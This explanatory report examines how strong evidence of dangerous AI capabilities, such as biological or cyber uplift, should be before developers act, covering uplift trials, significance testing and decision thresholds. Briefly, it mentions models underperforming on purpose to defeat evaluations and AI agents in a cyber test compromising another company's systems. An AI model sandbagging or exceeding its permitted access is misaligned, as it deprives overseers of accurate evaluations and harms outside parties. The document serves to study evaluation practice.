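# What standard of evidence a dangerous capability finding should meet before anyone acts on it

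## What a dangerous capability finding is and what it can trigger

A dangerous capability finding is a test result suggesting that an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into the computers that run a power grid. AI developers and some government bodies test for such capabilities before a model's release, and sometimes during training. A finding can lead a developer to add safeguards, delay the release or stop training. It rarely amounts to proof, so someone has to set an evidence standard, which is how strong the evidence must be before anyone takes a given action.

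*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot trial that shows how thin the evidence can be. The researchers asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government weapons laboratory, to insert a gene into *E. coli* bacteria, get the bacteria to produce the matching protein and prepare a sample for a machine that detects it. None of the ten had laboratory experience. The task is harmless, but the researchers picked it because a malicious actor might need similar skills. Five people, chosen at random, could use the internet and ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI model, while the other five had only the internet. Three people with the model and one without it finished on the first attempt. After a second attempt, the totals were four with the model and three without, and the machine had found the protein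 in samples from three people in the model group and two in the other. The researchers read this as "consistent with skills-based uplift occurring", where uplift is how much better people do with the model than with other resources. They also acknowledged that the trial was too small to yield a statistically significant result, so people could reasonably disagree about whether it is cause for concern.

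### What chance could explain

If the model made no difference to the first-attempt result of three finishers against one, the same four people would have finished whichever group they were in. There are 252 ways to assign ten people to two groups of five, and 132 of them split the four finishers at least as unevenly as three to one. Chance alone would therefore produce a gap at least this large 52% of the time. This 52% is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 5%. People often misread the p-value as the probability that there is no effect.

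A 95% confidence interval is a range around an estimate, calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated trials. At Los Alamos the observed gap was 40 percentage points (60% against 20%), and a standard method for small samples gives an interval from about −16 to +73 points. The result is therefore consistent with a model that slightly hinders novices and with one that helps them greatly. By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate on computer-based biology problems than novices with only the internet, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The whole interval is well above 1, the ratio that would mean no difference.

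A credible interval gives a range that contains the effect with a stated probability, which is what most people want to know, but it requires a starting assumption. Suppose someone begins by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely in both groups. After seeing the Los Alamos counts, that person should put 95% probability on a gap between roughly −20 and +70 points, and about 88% probability, or odds of about seven to one, on the model having helped at least a little. The result from the same ten people is nowhere near statistically significant, but both calculations are correct. A sceptic who started with lower expectations would end with lower odds, and the usual complaint against the method is that its results depend on the starting assumption.

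Power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. If the model raised the success rate from 20% to 60%, a trial with five people per group would reach significance only about 14% of the time, because only near-total splits (four successes against none, or five against none or one) pass the test. Anyone who waited for significance from this trial would miss that effect 86% of the time. The 5% convention limits how often people act on a danger that isn't there (a false alarm), but not how often they fail to act on a real one (a missed danger). Which error should worry people more depends on how much harm each would do.

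Reaching the usual target of 80% power in this example would take about 20 to 30 people per group. Some trials are much smaller. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an Anthropic trial of bioweapons planning with 8 to 10 people per group. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies" because people vary too much and outcomes are too hard to measure. Their conclusion seems too strong, given that Amazon has since run a trial with 527 participants, but they are right that nobody could repeat a large laboratory trial for every release.

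### The tests and what each one measures

Developers rely on four main kinds of test, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a survey of practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. Developers use the cheap tests to decide which models need the expensive ones.

Question benchmarks measure knowledge using questions with known answers, on topics such as virology or why an experiment failed. A developer can run them within days and compare a new model with its predecessor, but they stop being useful once the leading models all score near the top.

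Agent tasks give the model tools and a goal, such as finding the flaw in a program or breaking into a server, usually on isolated computers. They measure what the model can do without a person guiding it, so they are most directly relevant to cyberattacks and to models that act on their own.

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and judge its quality. One alarming exchange proves that the model can give such help. But *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) points out that it does not establish that novices would get this help reliably, or that they would have done worse with a search engine. The panels can also be small. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic's expert exercises for that model may have involved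 fewer than ten specialists, with three giving feedback on chemical weapons.

Human uplift trials, like the one at Los Alamos, compare people who have access to a model with people who do not. Early trials found no statistically significant uplift. Examples include a GPT-4 study listed in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) and the trial reported in Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Such trials come closest to measuring whether a model helps people cause harm, but they can take months.

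### From a score to a danger

Between any test result and a harm in the world lie several steps, and each calls for an inference.

A score can understate a model's ability if the model refuses to answer, the evaluators prompt it badly, or it underperforms on purpose. Elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance, is meant to guard against this. Scores can also be too high. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's Astra model scored 100% on a benchmark of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the flaws had appeared in the training data, so it built a second test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra still far outperformed its predecessor, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

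The model's ability also differs from that of a person using it. Zhang found that models working alone often beat the novices using them, so a benchmark can overstate what an untrained user can do with the model today and still be a fair guide to what a skilled user could do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the report of a large laboratory trial, suggests that benchmarks may also overestimate how much models help with practical laboratory work.

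The last step, from a capable person to actual harm, depends on how many people would try, what materials they could get and whether the police would stop them. Trial organisers tend to skip these obstacles by giving participants a goal, a laboratory and supplies, all of which an attacker would have to find. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that there is no agreed method for turning even the most realistic simulation into an estimate of risk.

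A significance test addresses only one weakness in this reasoning, which is that the result could be due to chance in who was assigned to each group. Even if the p-value were 0.001, every other step would still depend on judgement.

### Acceptable risk, dangerous ability and sufficient evidence

People who argue about dangerous capability findings often mix up three questions: how much risk is acceptable, which abilities count as dangerous, and how sure anyone must be that a model has them.

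A risk threshold sets how much risk is acceptable by limiting the likelihood and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from older industries. Under US aviation guidance, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the UK nuclear industry, the risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

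A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said in advance that it will add safeguards or take other action. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model counts as Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

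Koessler and colleagues regard risk thresholds as more principled than capability thresholds but too hard to measure for everyday use. They would have a company decide how much risk it accepts, trace how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and work out the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, which then guides most day-to-day decisions. In practice, companies have mostly skipped the first step. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve developers' safety policies and gave every one of them less than 25% for defining the risk it would tolerate. Many policies relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. It is hard to set a standard of evidence for whether a model has crossed a threshold when the company hasn't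 said how bad crossing it would be.

In the Astra case, the evidence standard is fairly easy to separate from the other two questions. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. On 1 September, it said it now believed Astra had reached that level. The threshold had not changed, but OpenAI had gathered more evidence. It had already started to act on the first, weaker statement.

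Anthropic's responses to uncertain findings have been more mixed. It gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make weapons. In September 2026 it judged, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel chemical or biological weapon, and it kept the existing biological safeguards on the related Claude Fable 5.1.

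Amazon set its standard of evidence before the trial that Gupta and colleagues report. Uplift counted only if it was significant at the 5% level after correction for multiple comparisons and amounted to at least 10% of the scoring scale. It had to meet both criteria when people planned an attack from scratch and when they revised an existing plan. Only the uplift for radiological weapons did. For chemical weapons, specialists rated the instruction in 69% of the model-assisted plans as expert-level, and the model's help with the non-scientific side of revised plans nearly met the criteria. Under Amazon's rule, this was not confirmed uplift, but a developer that acted on any uplift it could not rule out would have had grounds to treat chemical weapons the same way as radiological ones.

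### What a finding can trigger

The possible responses run from cheap to very expensive, though the order can shift from case to case.

| Action | Main cost | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| More testing | Days for benchmarks, up to months for a laboratory trial | Nothing to undo |
| Monitoring of use | Computing power | Yes, at once |
| Output filters | Some legitimate requests fail | Yes, at once |
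| Restricted access | Many users, including defenders, go without | Yes, by widening access |
| Delayed release | Lost revenue and benefits | Yes, but not the lost time |
| Halted training | Delay to this model and later ones | Yes, but not the lost time |

Amazon chose the less drastic responses on this list. It trained the model to address the radiological problem, updated its filters and repeated the tests before broad release. In the repeated tests, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

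OpenAI took nearly all of these steps within a month. It began on 7 August by tightening security, widening monitoring and halting internal work on Astra that did not meet the new controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, describes more demanding steps: a two-week pause in one stage of training for its latest models, a hold on its largest planned training run, and monitoring that used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it watched. OpenAI was responding both to the finding and to a separate incident in which AI agents running an OpenAI cyber test had compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI restarted a large paused run on 28 August, and its *Safety overview* (2026) dates Astra's release to 3 September, with the model's most advanced cyber abilities available at first only to a small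 group of testers.

Commitments to take the most drastic steps tend to be weak. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's safety policy required the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic replaced that policy with a substantially different version in February 2026. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers attach phrases like "may consider" to actions as significant as a pause.

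Every action in the table can be reversed, though with some loss. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot be reversed, because anyone can then copy them, strip out the safeguards and run the model in private. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can withdraw a model after clear misuse, and the online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes this point when it judges some misuse risks relatively low. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that withdrawal helps mainly with harms that build up gradually, and much less with a sudden catastrophe.

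### Four views of the evidence standard

People who would require statistical significance want a result that chance would rarely produce before anyone restricts a model, so they would treat the Los Alamos trial as a reason to run a bigger one. Under a precautionary standard, a developer acts on a serious possible danger without waiting for proof. In the strong form, it acts unless the evidence rules the danger out, which a trial of ten people could never do. People who favour weight of evidence, the approach toxicologists use, would judge the trial together with benchmarks, expert opinion and everything else known about the model, weighting each line of evidence by its quality and relevance. Drug-safety regulators start from signals, meaning information that suggests a possible new link between a drug and a harm. People who would apply this practice to AI would match the response to the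 signal, taking small, reversible steps after a weak result like this one and saving delays and halts for stronger evidence.

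## How the costs of the two errors set the bar

After the Los Alamos trial, someone who began with no opinion on whether the model helped should have been about 88% sure that it helped at least a little. Whether 88% is enough to act on, or whether 8% or 0.8% would do, depends on how bad a false alarm would be compared with a missed danger.

### The decision rule

Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous. Let C_F be the cost of a false alarm, which is what people lose if the developer acts and the model is safe. Let C_M be the cost of a missed danger, which is the harm that acting would have prevented. A developer that acts makes a mistake only if the model is safe, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × C_F. A developer that does nothing makes a mistake only if the model is dangerous, so its expected loss is p × C_M. Acting is the better choice when

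p × C_M > (1 − p) × C_F,

which rearranges to

p > C_F / (C_F + C_M).

The right-hand side is the bar. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the bar is 50%. If a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the bar is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. Only the ratio matters, so nobody needs to measure the total harm of a catastrophe, but someone has to say roughly how many times worse it would be than a false alarm. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) applies the same formula to deciding when a production process is reliable enough to approve.

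C_M includes only the harm that the action would prevent. If output filters would stop a third of attacks, only a third of the harm counts. If another developer is about to release an equally capable model, holding this one back may prevent very little.

Each action therefore has its own bar. Suppose a dangerous model would do 900 units of harm, unnecessary filters would do 1 unit and an unnecessary delay would do 100. If filters prevent a third of the dangerous model's harm, their bar is 1/(1 + 300), or about 0.3%. If a delay prevents all of it, its bar is 100/(100 + 900), or 10%. A developer that thinks there is a 5% chance of danger should add the filters and release on time.

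### When a test can change the decision

Suppose a developer thinks, before testing, that its new model has a 5% chance of being dangerous. The developer's test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 20% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 50 would be dangerous and 950 safe, and the test would sort them as follows.

| Test result | Dangerous models | Safe models | Chance that a model with this result is dangerous |
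|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| Negative | 10 | 760 | 1.3% |

Most of the flagged models are safe, because there were so many more safe models to begin with.

If the bar is 1%, the developer should act after either result, so the test should not change the decision. A developer who relies on the test anyway can do more harm than one who acts on every model. If a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed danger as 99, acting on all 1,000 models causes 950 units. Acting only on the flagged models causes 1,180, with 190 from the false alarms and 990 from the ten missed dangers.

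The test is useful if the bar is 10%, which means that a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Without the test, the developer would do nothing, because the 5% chance that a model is dangerous is below the bar, and the expected loss across 1,000 models would be 450. With it, the developer acts on the flagged models and the expected loss falls to 280. By the same arithmetic, this test can affect the decision only if a missed danger is between about 5 and 76 times as bad as a false alarm.

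When the bar is very low, a test becomes more useful mainly by missing fewer dangerous models. If this test caught 85% of them, a negative result would bring the probability of danger just below 1%, and the developer could reasonably stand down. Eliminating false positives would not achieve this, because a negative result would still leave the probability at 1.04%. Developers worried about catastrophe should therefore work on elicitation before they worry about tests being too sensitive.

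Doctors have worked this way for decades. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) sets two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. Below the lower one, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the higher one, the doctor should treat without testing. A test makes sense only in between. For the AI test above, with a 10% bar and ignoring the cost of the test itself, the two thresholds are about 3% and 31%. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe a patient whose probability of disease would be 98% after an abnormal exercise test and 76% after a normal one. Many doctors would skip the test because they would treat the patient either way.

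Before paying for an evaluation, then, a developer should write down what it would do after each possible result. If the answers are all the same, the money is probably better spent on a different test. There are exceptions, because tests that wouldn't change the decision alone can change it in combination. Two negative results from tests like the one above, for example, would bring the probability of danger down to 0.3%. This works only if the tests err for different reasons, and a model that underperforms on purpose could defeat both. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) lists other benefits of evaluations, such as better elicitation methods and shared reference points for debates about regulation.

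In practice, nobody knows the true catch rate of a dangerous capability test, and it probably varies. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model a set of tests that can underestimate a model's ability but never overestimate it. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level of danger, the chance of detecting that a model has crossed a threshold is 1 − e^(−kd), where k is the sensitivity and d is how far the model is past the threshold. This chance is zero at the threshold and rises from there. Tests that catch 80% of models at one distance past the threshold would catch only 15% of those a tenth as far past it. Developers that release frequent, slightly stronger models will often be testing models just past the threshold, where detection is worst.

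### Whether scientists should weigh the costs

Someone has to judge how bad each error would be, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether scientists should make that judgment. They call the problem inductive risk, the risk of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

Richard Rudner's classic 1953 argument is that scientists make value judgements as part of their job, because the job includes accepting and rejecting hypotheses. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be.

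The middle steps are hard to dispute because they restate the decision rule in words. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, attacked the first step. Rudner had noted that people might accept a batch of ball bearings and reject a batch of polio vaccine on equally strong evidence, because a bad vaccine does more harm. Jeffrey replied that the harm from a mistake varies even for the vaccine, since a doctor may want it for children and a vet for monkeys. Declaring the batch safe or unsafe for everyone will serve one of them badly, whereas a scientist who reports the probability that it is safe lets each of them apply their own bar.

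Jeffrey's advice suits dangerous capability findings because the same finding may be used to decide whether to add filters, delay or halt, and each action has a different bar. When a developer announces that it cannot rule out a dangerous capability, outsiders don't know whether it means a 2% chance or a 40% chance, so they cannot judge which of these actions the finding supports.

Rudner had anticipated this reply, and argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 70% has still accepted a hypothesis, namely that 70% is the right figure. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, though he considered this one of the most serious objections to his view. The objection seems less serious in practice, because people can report a probability and revise it later without treating it as settled. But they still have to decide when they have checked enough to report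 anything, and the harm an error could cause is a good reason to check more.

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that value judgements enter much earlier than either of them supposed. Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years and then counted liver tumours. Pathologists classified the same slides of female rat livers for the original study, again in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and again in 1990 for the paper industry, and got different counts each time. In the 1990 review, seven pathologists using new standards could not agree and settled cases by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after that review.

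Pathologists who call more borderline growths malignant will miss fewer cancers but raise more false alarms. Hiding which rats received which dose would normally spread these errors evenly across the treated and untreated animals. It could not do so here, because the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers, and most of the borderline growths were in those same animals. Douglas concludes that the pathologists had to consider which mistake would be worse. She does not think that values can count as evidence, so in her view wanting dioxin to be safe is no reason to believe that it is.

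Reporting both a strict and a lenient count and letting the regulator choose works when there is only one ambiguity, and a defender of Jeffrey could say the pathologists should have done that. But AI evaluators face many ambiguities at once, including whether a nearly correct protocol counts as a success, whether a refusal counts as a failure and how long to keep trying to elicit a better answer. At Los Alamos, the gap between the groups halved after the second attempt, and either figure could reasonably be emphasised. A report that included every combination of these choices would contain too many results for the reader to absorb.

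Later work mostly supports a modest version of Douglas's conclusion. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but argues that scientists who advise policymakers cannot avoid value judgements. For example, an evaluator who has to describe a risk as either "low" or "moderate" must decide which way to round. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, concede that some versions of the argument fail, but argue that no formal method can settle the trade-offs in scientific work. This suggests that AI evaluators should report probabilities and raw counts, as Jeffrey wanted, and also explain how they handled borderline cases and which error those decisions make more likely.

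### When more evidence is worth the wait

The worked example also shows how long a developer should wait for a test result. With a 10% bar, the test reduced the expected loss by the equivalent of 170 false alarms per 1,000 models, or 0.17 per model. If the action is a three-month delay, a false alarm delays the release by 13 weeks, so the test is worth a little over two weeks of waiting. Even a perfect test would be worth less than six weeks. These figures assume that the developer holds the model back while waiting. If people are already using it, waiting also leaves them exposed.

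Waiting is worth more when one of the options is irreversible, provided there is still something to learn. Economists call this extra value quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

The bar is usually lower for an action that the developer can reverse, because a false alarm does harm only until someone discovers the mistake. How much lower depends on whether the developer could also reverse a decision not to act. Suppose restricting a safe model does 1 unit of harm a week, leaving a dangerous one unrestricted does 9, and a four-week trial will determine whether the model is dangerous. The developer is about to publish the model's weights. Waiting for the trial does 4 units of harm if the model is safe. Publishing does 468 units in the first year alone if the model is dangerous, because nobody can recall the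 weights. Waiting is therefore justified if the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 4/(4 + 468), or about 0.8%.

If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, it can add the restriction after the trial, so waiting risks only four weeks of harm, or 36 units. The bar for an immediate restriction is then 4/(4 + 36), or 10%, the same as for a permanent one. Being able to lift a restriction is therefore a weak argument for imposing it now unless much of the harm would come early or be hard to stop later.

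The case for waiting also depends on where the information comes from. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher, the economists who introduced the idea, assumed people would learn a development's consequences over time whether or not it went ahead. But people can learn some facts about AI models only by building and using them. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) argues that restraint now preserves the option of halting later, but it also judges that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models looks premature in hindsight, because stronger models had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. The second reason is stronger, because the absence of harm does not show that the risk was worth taking at the time.

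A developer that intends to pause for safety research must also choose when to do so. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares an early pause with a later one of the same length. The early pause is better if research is equally productive at both times and its lessons still apply to later models. Waiting is better only if stronger models make the research more productive and the early lessons would have gone out of date. Both conditions are plausible for AI, but models built before the later pause would have less protection.

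### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 30 governments and international organisations helped to guide, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Acting early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society vulnerable. The review makes no policy recommendations, so it does not say where the bar should be.

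The dilemma resembles a choice between risking a false alarm and risking a missed danger, with two complications. An early measure can fail to prevent much harm even when the danger is real, so taking it requires stronger evidence than its supporters suppose. The probability of danger also changes while people are measuring it. By the time a six-month laboratory trial ends, the developer may have replaced the model.

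*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that harms in complex systems can spread very quickly, so regulators who wait for enough evidence may get it only after intervention has become costlier or less effective.

Anthropic was not the only developer to add safeguards because it could not rule out a danger. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers did so in 2025. They call a promise tied to a capability threshold an if-then commitment. Such a commitment saves time by settling in advance what the developer will do, but it leaves the evidence standard open unless it also specifies how probable it must be that the model has reached the threshold.

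The dilemma is less severe for actions that produce evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that regulators should first aim to help people identify and study AI risks. It warns that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for better evidence to delay regulation. A requirement to test models and report the results usually does little harm if the models turn out to be safe, so little evidence is needed to justify it. People who sincerely want more evidence before acting can also support such a requirement in the meantime.

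### Tiny probabilities of catastrophe

As the cost of a missed danger grows, the bar falls towards zero. Suppose halting a safe training run would cost $1 billion, the possible catastrophe is human extinction, and someone values each of 8 billion lives at $10 million. The bar for a halt is then a probability of catastrophe of about 1 in 80 million. No evaluation could show that the probability is lower than that, so the developer would have to halt whatever the evidence.

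Philosophers know this problem as Pascal's mugging, an idea that *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom. A stranger threatens to cause astronomical harm unless you hand over your money. You are almost certain the threat is empty, but if the harm is large enough, the expected loss from refusing is still greater than the loss of your money. Most people think handing it over would be absurd.

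One reply is that AI catastrophe is not that improbable. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) defends the principle that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He accepts that Pascal's mugging is a reasonable worry in general, but thinks it is irrelevant to AI because the probabilities people give for disaster are far from tiny. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next 100 years at around 10%.

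This is a good reason to take the subject seriously, as Price set out to show, but it does not settle what to do about a single finding. Someone could consistently estimate the risk over a century at 10% and the risk from one particular release at one in a million.

Estimates this small are also unreliable. Price recalls that NASA managers put the risk of losing a space shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while their engineers thought it was about 1 in 100. If an analyst reports a risk of 1 in 80 million, the chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake is much greater than the reported risk. This is a reason to doubt reassuring estimates as well as alarming ones.

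Acting also has remote dangers. A halt might delay a defence against a pandemic or let a less careful developer take the lead. Anyone who counts one-in-80-million chances of harm from not acting must also count such chances of harm from acting. Nobody can estimate either, so they give little guidance.

A more radical response is to replace expected value with stochastic dominance as the decision rule, as *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) proposes. Under this rule, one option is clearly better only if it offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of outcome, and a better chance of reaching some. Keeping your wallet gives you a better chance of a slightly better day, but handing it over very slightly improves your chance of avoiding an astronomical harm, so neither option dominates and you may refuse. However, applied to a developer's options alone, this weaker rule would often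 leave the developer free to do as it likes even when the danger is considerable.

When nobody can assign probabilities, some statisticians recommend the minimax rule, choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss. If acting on a false finding costs 1 and ignoring a true one costs 99, a developer following this rule would act every time, however reassuring the evidence. Jeffrey thought the rule was too pessimistic as a general policy but might suit some situations, and he complained that nobody had explained which.

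The simplest solution is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off. This would not affect most dangerous capability findings, such as the positive result in the worked example, which left a 17% chance of danger. But the cut-off would have to apply to the total risk from all releases, which no single developer can see. Applying it to each release separately would be unsafe, because 1,000 releases that each carried a risk just under one in a million could have a combined risk approaching one in 1,000.

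## The case for requiring statistical significance

Tests for dangerous capabilities produce many results, and some will look alarming even if the model is harmless. A developer that tests ten harmless models a year on 20 measures each, and treats any p-value below 5% as a warning, should expect about ten false alarms a year. People who would require statistical significance before anyone restricts a model want to keep the number of false alarms low and to know it in advance.

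The best argument for requiring statistical significance is that it limits discretion. An evaluator who measures many things can nearly always find one that supports the conclusion they want. A worried person can point to the task on which the model helped most, while a company about to launch a product can point to the task on which it didn't help at all. If both sides agree on an outcome and a significance level before the trial, neither can change the standard after seeing the results. Amazon's trial, reported by Gupta and colleagues, worked this way, so the company already had a rule for the near miss on chemical weapons.

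A fixed rule is also useful to a regulator. A government that delays a release costs the developer money and keeps the model from people who would benefit, so it needs reasons that the developer, a court and the next government can check. A statistically significant result on a test that the regulator announced beforehand is such a reason. Giving every developer the same test also makes it harder for officials to single out a company they dislike.

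Other sciences have learned to distrust weak results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards, notes that large projects in psychology reproduced fewer than half of the published findings they tested. It recommends a p-value below 0.5% for new claims about AI's effects, a tenth of the usual threshold, because false positives in a young field set bad precedents. It also advises researchers to describe evidence as "suggestive", "strong" or "very strong" rather than just significant or not. That advice is hard to reconcile with using a single cut-off to trigger a decision.

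### Choosing the two error rates

The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson worked out the logic of these tests around 1930. An evaluator starts with a null hypothesis, usually that the model makes no difference, and an alternative, such as that it raises people's scores by one point. The evaluator chooses α, the highest acceptable chance of a false alarm, which means rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true. Among the tests that stay within this limit, the evaluator picks the one with the smallest β, the chance of missing a real danger. The test's power is 1 − β.

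Over the long run, someone who applies this procedure to many harmless models will raise a false alarm about at most a fraction α of them.

The mathematics doesn't require the usual choices of 5% for α and 20% for β. Neyman and Pearson compared the two errors to convicting an innocent man and acquitting a guilty one, and they left the investigator to decide how to balance them. With a fixed number of participants, lowering one error rate raises the other. The usual choices allow a missed-danger rate four times the false-alarm rate, but the missed-danger rate should be the lower of the two if missing a danger would do far more harm than a false alarm.

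### OpenAI's GPT-4 study

The best-known dispute about significance in this field concerns OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). The company recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half had only the internet. The experts with GPT-4 used a version that answered dangerous questions without refusing. Everyone did five written research tasks covering the stages of creating a biological threat, from the initial idea to release.

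Graders scored the answers for accuracy on a 10-point scale without knowing which participants had access to GPT-4. Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on average than experts without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. The gains in completeness were similar, at 0.82 and 0.41 points. None of the differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons, and the company concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift".

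The correction matters because OpenAI made many comparisons. It measured five outcomes (accuracy, completeness, innovation, time taken and how hard people found the tasks) on five tasks in two groups. That makes 50 comparisons, although OpenAI did not state how many it counted. If the model had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would have a p-value below 5% is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%.

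The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the significance level by the number of comparisons. With 50 comparisons, each one has to reach 0.1% instead of 5%. The chance of even one false alarm is then at most 5%, whether or not the comparisons are independent. But the correction makes real effects harder to detect, and it is stricter than necessary when outcomes rise and fall together, as accuracy and completeness probably do.

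OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, because it would not have corrected for multiple comparisons. The same answers could therefore be significant or not, depending on how many other things the researchers chose to test.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that OpenAI should not have used the correction. He thought it suited a search through many possible effects without a particular hypothesis, whereas this study had one obvious question, whether the model makes people more accurate. He also pointed out that on the formulation task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8 out of 10, the level OpenAI had treated as concerning, compared with one of the 25 without it. On each of the five tasks, more experts reached that level with GPT-4 than without it, which Marcus compared to five coins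 all landing the same way, a 1 in 32 chance.

Marcus has good support for his point about total accuracy, but the two patterns are weaker evidence than he suggests. If GPT-4 made no difference, the model group would still have at least four of the five high scorers on the formulation task about 17% of the time. Marcus also picked this result out of ten such comparisons, which is the kind of selection that corrections for multiple comparisons are meant to discourage. The coin comparison fails because the same people did all five tasks. If the stronger experts happened to be in the model group, they would tend to do better on every task. In the extreme case where results on the tasks were perfectly correlated, the chance of all five favouring the model would be 1 in 2.

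The case for counting the accuracy result depends on when OpenAI chose total accuracy as its main outcome, and its report doesn't mention making that choice before the data came in. Readers can reasonably treat the result as significant if they believe OpenAI would have chosen accuracy anyway, or insist on a statistical correction if they doubt it. Repeating the study with more experts and a single test chosen in advance, as Marcus proposed, would be a good way to settle the matter.

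OpenAI itself had doubts about relying on significance, noting that many statistical methods aim to minimise false positives, whereas false negatives could be much more harmful when evaluating model risk. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, added that the scoring could hide real improvement. Participants who missed an early step got no credit for later ones, so someone who made one early mistake could score about the same as someone who found nothing.

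### What 25 people per group could detect

Researchers can calculate the smallest effect that a trial would reliably detect. They usually measure it in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's scores vary. For two equal groups of n people, the formula is approximately

smallest detectable effect = (z_α + z_β) × √(2/n),

where z_α and z_β are numbers from the normal distribution that correspond to the two error rates. With a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement, a 5% significance level gives z_α = 1.645, and 80% power gives z_β = 0.842. For 25 people per group, √(2/25) is 0.283, so the smallest detectable effect is

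(1.645 + 0.842) × 0.283 ≈ 0.70 standard deviations.

If OpenAI counted 50 comparisons, the corrected level of 0.1% raises z_α to 3.090, and the smallest detectable effect becomes

(3.090 + 0.842) × 0.283 ≈ 1.1 standard deviations.

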